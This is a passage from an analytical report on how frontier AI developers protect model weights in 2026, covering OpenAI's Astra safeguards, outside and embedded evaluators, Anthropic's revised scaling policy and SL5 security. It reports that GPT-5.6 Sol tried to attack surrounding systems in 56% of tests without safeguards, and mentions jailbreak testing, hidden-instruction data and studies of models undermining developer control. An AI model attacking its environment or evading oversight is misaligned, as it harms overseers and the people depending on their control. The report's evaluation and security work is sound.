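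The two days are misleading, though, because OpenAI had started acting on August 7, nearly four weeks before the release. Its framework doesn't forbid releasing a Critical model, but requires protection that sufficiently reduces the risk, both during development and at release. By September, OpenAI believed it had that protection.

It gave several reasons. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in deliberate attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring of Astra's behaviour for customers, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities.

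With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write attacks demonstrating that a flaw was real, compared with 92% under the access intended for vetted defenders. Four outside companies also looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

These results have limits. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, someone making ten attempts would get past them at least once about 59% of the time. The filters and account checks would then have to stop those requests. Astra's perfect record in the break-in test is encouraging, but OpenAI later added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. The monitoring for customers can also miss harmful behaviour or react too late.

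More importantly, the reasons mostly concern what customers could do with Astra and what Astra might do by itself, and they don't show that the weights were safe from theft. A stolen copy would have been just as dangerous on September 2 as on September 4, so we can't learn much from the release date about whether the threshold affected weight security. The more important dates are when the first checkpoint with these abilities existed and when OpenAI finished strengthening its protection of the weights.

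The threshold seems to have affected development. OpenAI stopped work that didn't meet its new requirements, some of it for weeks. It is harder to tell how much of the slowdown came from the threshold, because the two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and would probably have happened anyway. Fortune quoted OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and the company cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra.

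A firmer rule on weight security would have specified in advance which attackers the company must be able to protect a Critical model's weights from, and kept training paused until the company showed that it could. If OpenAI had met that standard before the weights existed, it could have rated Astra on Monday and released it on Wednesday without raising the same doubts.

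## Checking the evidence and the security from outside

A developer that says its model needs SL3 security, and already has it, is making one claim about what the model can do and another about how well the company protects the weights. Overstating the model's danger wastes money on security, and understating it leaves the weights exposed. The company has a commercial interest in both claims, so outsiders have good reason to want them checked. During 2026, outside evaluators got much better access for checking claims about models, but very little outside checking of weight security has become public.

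### What evaluators need to see

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a model may miss a dangerous ability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that wider access would make such false negatives less likely. It describes three access levels, each including the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
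|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts, read the answers and written reasoning, use a helpful-only version, switch off filters | The model's standing instructions, topics left out of training, brief statements about the company's own results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Train the model further on the evaluator's own data, see the probabilities behind its answers | A detailed description of the company's evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | Models that are significantly more capable than the last |
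| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change the model's internal activity, design new kinds of training for it | Full internal reports, test transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

Seeing the probabilities helps because sampling often misses rare answers. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 99% chance of never seeing it. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate directly how likely the model is to give that answer.

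The same access can also correct a false positive, where evaluators overestimate the danger. With more time and information, they can rerun a surprising test and check whether a software fault caused the result.

AL1 is a weak basis for decisions about weight security, because a thief could train the model further and evaluators at AL1 can't. Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was clearly feasible for frontier companies, and said that no outside evaluator had yet tried AL3 on a closed model.

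Outside evaluators often got less time than even AL1 requires. The European Union's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have but can seldom build new ones or repeat those that failed.

Wider access can make the weights less secure. An evaluator who sees the probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture, which a thief also needs to know. Access to the internal activity might allow someone to reconstruct some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can limit these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and recording what they do. Some evaluators also work for several developers and could unintentionally carry know-how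 from one to another.

Companies can also withdraw access, since much of it is voluntary. In September 2026, Kelly relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic to test (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

### METR's review of the February report

An outsider can also check a developer's reasoning without testing the model. METR did this for the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the evidence inadequate, for reasons detailed in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

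The crucial question in Anthropic's survey of 16 staff was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have shown a unanimous "Unlikely".

Five people initially chose an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, and later reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey, because mistakes in the other direction go uncorrected. METR also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from its updated review.

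The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff were told in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and the crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR's more fundamental objection was to how Anthropic inferred risk from ability. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and that this was enough to call the risk low. But progress could still speed up enormously if a model did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR said it was uncertain about this inference. It also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous sciences.

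METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%. It also wanted Anthropic to report how long respondents had used the model, and to track harder evidence, such as the efficiency of its training methods and its research spending.

METR accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests and partly because customers had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Evidence from customer use is a sensible basis for judging a released model, but it comes too late to help a developer choose a security level. METR also began its review in March, after Opus 4.6 went on sale, and published it in May.

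### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises a related objection to testing only the finished model shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It also reveals little about a company's monitoring or how staff respond to warnings. Apollo proposes embedding evaluators in the company, with access equivalent to an employee's.

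Anthropic started such an arrangement with METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave METR's team equipment and workspace, and kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave up the power to block a report altogether. This is an improvement for METR, because Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review of the company's February report, although it neither did so nor redacted anything.

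Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company looks for in an evaluator, including expertise and independence. For example, an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's independence deserves more scrutiny than a nonprofit's because its main business includes helping customers deploy AI. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see and report, or settled how to pay for them.

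METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on November 5. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR for much of the reasoning behind its conclusions.

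The access also changed what the public knew about a capability threshold. In the private version of its August report, Anthropic was less certain than in the public one that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

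Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate but left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. Doubling the pace of AI progress is one of two ways to reach that threshold, for which Anthropic recommends roughly SL4. Nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to tell 1.97 times from 2 times, so the security decision shouldn't depend on that difference.

### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

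In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four organisations, but their terms are narrower than Altman promised.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
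| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a test of its monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December, unpaid, nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

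Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the other terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

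Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for three weeks. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo may only say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is similarly open about its restrictions. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will publish which ones OpenAI refused. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the company's management will see the parts that OpenAI removes. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation, because a company's strongest unreleased model may be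 the one a foreign state most wants to steal.

Critics thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with anyone not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but agreed that it didn't fulfil the promise.

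OpenAI's assessors mostly study whether its models misbehave and whether anyone would notice. They don't test how much a terrorist group would gain from the weights or whether a criminal gang could steal them, so even excellent reports could leave the choice between SL3 and SL4 unresolved.

### What ASL-3 security covers

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard specifies which attackers it covers, so a reviewer has something definite to check. The version in force when Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025 covered criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover states that specifically target the company, or a small number of other groups with comparable resources.

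It also excluded every "sophisticated insider". Anthropic had widened this exclusion eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The company defined such an insider as someone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request more access.

The definition depends on access, not skill, so it covers the people who could steal the weights most easily. It also makes the protection against outsiders unclear. ASL-3 should stop a criminal syndicate, but the syndicate could bribe an engineer whom ASL-3 excludes from its scope. A reviewer would have to ask Anthropic whether such a theft counts as a failure of the standard.

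When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it described more than 100 controls to prevent or detect theft. They included the two-person rule for access to the weights and the limits on outbound data, both still in use in 2026. Anthropic also described a ban on unapproved software on staff computers and stricter checks on changes to important systems.

Anthropic also acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that no frontier developer meets the standard for security against the most capable state attackers. A company gains little by inventing a weakness in its own security, so the admission is fairly good evidence about Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about competitors, whose internal security Anthropic can't inspect.

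### Using a model without stealing it

Security reviewers also have to define what counts as a breach. In April 2026, a small group of outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview without permission through an Anthropic contractor's access. Anthropic had kept the model from the general public because of its hacking ability, so this was a serious failure of access control. But using the model didn't give the group its weights, so Anthropic could still close the account, and any safeguards on that access still applied.

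The incident is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's two-person rule or data limits work, because the group didn't need to get past either. It does show that a contractor's access can defeat a restriction on who may use a model. A reviewer should check whether the same contractors, accounts or passwords could also give access to the systems that hold the weights.

### The December security reviews

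On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale, which is too low to reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

Both sources are anonymous, and the difference between "at" and "just below" matters because a company just below SL3 may also have a gap against organised criminals or corrupt insiders. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both companies as below level 3. The rating also applies to each company as a whole, as *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out. A company might guard its newest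 model more closely than an older one, and a single rating would not show this.

The account is still plausible because it fits what Anthropic has published. SL3 covers insiders and ASL-3 excludes many of them, so a company that met ASL-3 exactly could fall just short of SL3. The account also fits Thiergart's informal estimate from May 2025, which put most frontier developers between SL2 and SL3. If the account and the estimate are both right, the two leading companies may not have moved up a full level in a year and a half, while their models became far more attractive to states.

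Both companies know that states are interested in them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that they were recruiting from American intelligence agencies. Former intelligence officers can tell a company how a foreign service would approach its staff, but as employees they can't give the public an independent opinion. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) adds that stronger security could be very expensive for the companies, which gives them a reason to prefer a generous rating.

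### Why security is harder to verify

An evaluator can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to do the task once. No single test can prove that a company would stop a class of attackers, because that claim covers every route they might take. If a tester breaks in, the security is inadequate, but a tester who fails may have overlooked a supplier or an inattentive guard that a real attacker would have found.

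Repeated attempts give statistical evidence, but realistic attempts are expensive. Suppose "can likely thwart" means that an operation succeeds at most 20% of the time. Testers would need 14 independent attempts to fail in a row to show this with 95% confidence, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 4%. The table uses RAND's upper budget for an operation of each class.

| Level to verify | One realistic attempt | Cost of 14 attempts |
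|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million | Up to $14 million |
| SL4 | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million | Up to $140 million |
| SL5 | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion | Up to $14 billion |

By comparison, running Claude Opus 4.6 through a long simulated cyberattack 14 times would cost about $1,200 at the price the AI Security Institute gave. AI agents can also make the digital part of a security test cheaper, but they can't show whether an engineer would take a bribe.

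A model's weights also stay the same between tests, while a company's security keeps changing as staff join and leave, engineers update software, and the company rents new data centres. If testers find a flaw after five attempts and the company repairs it, the system is safer, but the earlier failed attempts tested a different system.

Secrecy also makes security harder to check from outside. Evaluators can publish a model's score on a virology test without making theft easier, but a full account of a company's defences would help intruders. A company may also not know that its weights have been stolen, since a thief can copy a file without removing it. The absence of any known theft is therefore modest evidence of good security.

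### What a credible check would contain

In a credible review, the reviewers would first state which attackers they considered and what they excluded. A conclusion that a developer is "secure against organised crime" means little if they excluded every employee whom criminals might bribe. They would also need a list of every copy of the weights, including old checkpoints and copies on rented servers or used in tests.

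Reviewers could then check whether the controls work in practice. If the company says that two people approve every access, the reviewers can pick 60 accesses at random from the logs and look for both approvals. If 5% of accesses lacked an approval, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The reviewers must also check that the logs are complete, since a thief or careless administrator might leave no record.

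Attack tests can be cheaper if the testers sometimes start with inside access. The company can give them an engineer's laptop and password and see how far they get, which tests the inner defences directly without spending months getting past the outer ones. If attackers get past each of two independent barriers 30% of the time, they get past both 9% of the time. But if one administrator's password opens both, they get past both 30% of the time, so the reviewers should look especially hard for anything the barriers share.

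The company's ability to detect theft of the weights needs a separate test. The testers could try to move out a harmless file as large as the weights, without warning the security staff, and time how long it takes someone to notice and stop the transfer. The result would show whether the limit on outbound data is strict enough given how long the company actually takes to respond, which inspecting the settings can't establish.

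Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic already expected its audits to include several of these elements: independent validation of its assumptions about attackers, sampling of controls, and broad tests by expert attackers. For SL4 and above, private reviewers would probably need government help, because intelligence agencies know the most about what their foreign counterparts can do.

The company could keep the technical findings confidential and still publish enough for outsiders to judge the review. The public version would name the reviewers and who paid them, and give the dates, the attackers covered, the systems left out and the level reached. It would also state how many serious flaws remained unfixed and whether the company had limited what the reviewers could see or say. A board committee or regulator could receive the full report, as OpenAI's safety committee will from Transluce. The rating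 should expire, perhaps after a year or whenever the company moves its weights to new systems.

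## Acting when the required security level cannot be reached

A model's evaluation results can require more security than any company has. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, but the December security reviews rated both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. A developer with such a model can respond in several ways, some of which do little to prevent its theft.

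### What each response does about theft

| Response | What speaks for it | Main drawback | Effect on theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay training | The developer can build the security before the weights exist | Rivals may move ahead | Large for the delayed model, none for existing ones |
| Restrict internal use | Fewer people and systems work with the model | Slows the company's research, including safety research | Some, if fewer people and machines can reach the weights |
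| Withhold release | Customers can't misuse or distil the model | Lost revenue | Little, because the weights stay on the company's servers |
| Proceed and disclose the gap | The company keeps its position, and outsiders can judge the risk | The weights stay exposed | None directly |
| Seek government help | Intelligence agencies have knowledge and powers that companies lack | Slow, and gives the government influence over the company | Possibly large, but only after years |
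| Coordinate with rivals | No company loses ground by being careful | Hard to agree on and to verify | Large if the others keep their word |

Delaying training is the surest way to protect a new model from theft, because its weights don't exist yet. But a delay doesn't stop a spy from stealing the company's existing models or the new methods its staff keep developing.

Withholding release is much less useful against theft. If a developer finishes a model that could automate AI research and decides not to sell access to it, an intruder could still copy the weights. The developer does avoid putting copies on the many servers, some of them rented, that would run the model for customers, but a state that can't buy access to the model or distil it has more reason to steal it.

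Restrictions on internal use protect the weights only if they reduce the number of people or machines that can access the weights. A rule against using the model for certain projects wouldn't do that. At the extreme, a developer could encrypt all copies of the weights, store them on disconnected drives and split the key among several people. This would make theft very hard, but it would also prevent anyone from using or studying the model.

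### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

For more than two years, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety and security measures. The company was supposed to stop training or deploying a model if it couldn't provide the protections the model needed.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that the promise always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version had a broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. This exception was in a footnote, and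 many readers took the promise to be firmer than it was.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends security of roughly SL4 for the industry. For its own models, Anthropic commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections. For models that automate research, it also promises "moonshot" projects to look for unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers, which it had launched by April.

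Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could show governments and other companies that the danger had arrived, but its biology results were too ambiguous for that. Governments had also come to care more about competitiveness and economic growth than about AI safety. Finally, Anthropic thought that a single company might be unable to provide the protections that later models would need. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

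The last reason explains only part of the change. RAND's judgement concerned SL5, while the security that Anthropic now merely recommends is roughly SL4. SL4 may also be out of reach for a single company at an acceptable cost, but RAND's judgement about SL5 doesn't show that it is.

Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet. It rejected this option because doing so would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

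Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because that finding could force it to take very expensive measures or pause. Anthropic faced this incentive in February, when it judged from mixed results that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for new biological weapons. A company has less reason to bias its findings if it can admit that a model has crossed a threshold without having to stop.

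### Marginal risk

The new policy also gives more weight to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose. Under the old policy, Anthropic aimed to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did.

An invented example shows why a company might reason this way about theft. Six companies each have an equally dangerous model and an independent 10% chance of having it stolen within a year.

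| Situation | Chance that a thief gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| Five companies at 10%, and the sixth has no such model | 41% |
| All six companies at 10% | 47% |
| Five companies at 10%, and the sixth improves to 2% | 42% |
| All six companies improve to 2% | 11% |

Each of the six companies can truthfully say that its model adds only six percentage points to the total risk. The total falls by about five points if one company pays for better security, and by 36 if all six do. If the thief targets whichever company has the weakest security, one company's upgrade barely reduces the total.

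Marginal-risk reasoning is accurate for each company but leads to a bad result when all of them use it. It also assumes that other companies' models are equally capable. The company with the most capable model can't claim that a thief could get an equally capable model elsewhere, so the argument is weakest for the companies whose models most need protection.

Anthropic limits its own use of the argument that a developer can go ahead because its marginal contribution to risk is small. If it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly for this reason, its risk report must compare its models and protections with those of its competitors. The report must also explain the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must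 approve the report, whereas normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic has also promised to say when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic would still have to pause in one situation. If it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it must have a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

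This keeps the old promise where a pause would have the smallest downside. But it may rarely apply, since a company seldom has clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead. The obligation also ends when a competitor catches up, even though a second dangerous model doesn't make the first any harder to steal.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has also committed to making a significant effort to match a rival's protections if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a similar cost. If Google moved its best model to SL4 and showed that this was affordable, Anthropic would have to try to do the same. A company could therefore raise its competitors' security by improving its own, but this depends on one company improving first.

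Google DeepMind likewise treats its highest level, SL4 for automated AI research, as one the whole field should adopt. It presented this as a recommendation, whereas Anthropic made a promise and later withdrew it. If an evaluation now showed that a model could automate AI research, both companies would recommend roughly the same security, but neither would be obliged to reach it alone.

### The dispute over the pause

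Critics say Anthropic has removed the link between evaluation results and what the company does. Suppose tests show that a new model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, and the company's security is still near SL3. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to provide the required protections, stop, or publicly invoke the exception. Under the current policy, Anthropic has to publish a risk report, continue its security projects and, if the public report leaves out important information, get an outside review. It has to stop only if it is clearly ahead of its rivals.

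The finding therefore still has consequences, but mostly for disclosure. Williams and Freund worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and keeping it would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious. They don't expect the same effect from a report in which the company calls the risk too high but defends its decision to go ahead. They also worry that companies which modelled their policies on Anthropic's will weaken their own without adding anything in return.

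Anthropic was still losing support over the change nine months later. On November 18, 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the decision to drop the unilateral pause commitments. The statement itself accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its signatories held widely differing views on AI and included both safety researchers and people who want faster progress.

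Defenders answer that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If the most careful company stopped and the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to study the most advanced models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made this case in a blog post that Williams and Freund discuss. Karnofsky acknowledged that moving away from the implied promise to pause was the biggest change in the new version, and stressed how much effort ASL-3 security had taken.

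Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If the company left that promise in its policy and then used the exception, they thought, it would have an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do, and they noted that Anthropic had not weakened any protections already in place. But they thought it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and that it should push harder for regulation if collective action is really the problem.

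The case against pausing alone is weaker for weight security than for other safeguards, because a company also loses its lead if someone steals its model. Suppose Anthropic had a nine-month lead over a less careful developer. It would lose six months of that lead by pausing for six months, and all nine if that developer stole its model. A pause that completely prevented the theft would preserve more of the lead, on average, only if the chance of theft without it was above two-thirds. For a six-week pause, the threshold would be about 15%.

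This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, so the true cut-offs are lower. It suggests that defenders are right to doubt long pauses by a single company, but their argument doesn't rule out short ones to complete a security upgrade that is nearly finished. It also matters whether the pause would improve security. A company that stopped training for six months without spending anything on its defences would give up its lead and leave its existing weights as exposed as before.

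Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, rejects the assumption that rivals would race just as hard whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which its good practices spread to other companies. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic also draws others into a race for superintelligence by competing at the frontier, and that even the best practices it is spreading are woefully inadequate. If this is right, Anthropic is partly responsible for some of the risk it attributes to other developers, and the marginal risk it adds is larger than it appears.

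### What SL5 would take

One reason to dispute the value of a pause is that the highest security level, SL5, takes years to build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of what this involves. The task force behind it, which includes security staff from frontier AI companies, published a first draft in March 2026. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft adapts ten families of controls from a US government security catalogue and covers only the measures that need the longest preparation.

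The main case is a company approaching fully automated AI research. Its model weights would sit in enclaves inside the isolated network that SL5 requires. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only software that the company had tested and signed. Staff could not write and run code interactively there. The model's research experiments would run outside the enclave, in confined parts of the wider network.

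As at SL4, a physical limit would slow outgoing data, so someone would have to carry large transfers between buildings on encrypted drives. This could be a serious problem for a company that trains one model across several data centres. The draft speculatively suggests that such a company might exchange its training updates once a day by carrying drives between sites.

The buildings would resemble the rooms where governments handle secret intelligence. They would have radio shielding and interlocking doors, no wireless devices, and generally no windows. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and anyone without authorisation would need an escort.

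Some of the requirements are beyond any AI company's control:

- **Chips.** The processors must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or attacks the hardware physically. Current commercial chips fall short, and manufacturers need years to design new security features.
- **People.** Companies can check and monitor their staff, but they lack the government's powers and information. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a top intelligence service. The alternatives include classified contracts, shared intelligence and new legal powers.
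- **Incoming data.** An attacker could hide instructions or poisoned examples in data that the company brings into the network. The best available methods for detecting these don't work against sophisticated attackers.

According to the draft, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the models that most need SL5 could arrive before anyone can provide it. Even a company that had prepared everything else would need up to six months for the final switch, so it would have to decide based on a forecast, before it had a finished model to evaluate.

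*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls securing weights against top-tier attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. That difficulty is a good reason to start early and ask governments for help, but it does not settle what a developer should do with a dangerous model in the meantime.

### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic no longer promises to pause, but it said explicitly in version 3.1 of its policy that it can still choose to. It had already stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after the July security incidents, as Nolan (2026) reported in September.

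On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No incident had prompted the delay. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company wanted time to "improve the security guarding its model weights" as well as the model's alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical staff away from the teams that advance its models' abilities. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

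Anthropic announced other measures at the same time, which some reports conflated with the delay. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. It had also limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The pause in releases addresses possible misuse by customers, not the security of the weights. Of these measures, only the training delay prevents the company from producing new weights before it has improved its security.

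The delay does little to slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is far below six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

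Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These delays are all much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped slower development might provide.

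However, the delay's effect on weight security depends on how Anthropic uses the six weeks, so two or three days is the wrong measure of it. If Anthropic makes changes that would be difficult once training has started, such as rebuilding the systems that will store the checkpoints, the model will be better protected throughout training. The delay adds little if Anthropic makes only changes that it could have made during the first weeks of training, when the checkpoints are still weak. Six weeks is far too short for the new buildings and chips that SL5 requires.

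Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Like OpenAI's requirements for Astra, this condition doesn't specify which attackers the weights must be protected against, so outsiders won't be able to tell in January whether Anthropic met its aim or just decided to stop waiting.

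*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. This is weak evidence against the view that a company can't afford to slow down alone, because it reflects only one day's share price and investors might react differently to a delay of a year.

Amodei still opposes stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, he instead proposed legislation to slow development. One option would block companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless they had improved safety and security to match. This is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, so no company would fall behind its American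 rivals by complying.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI research. It said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down on its own.

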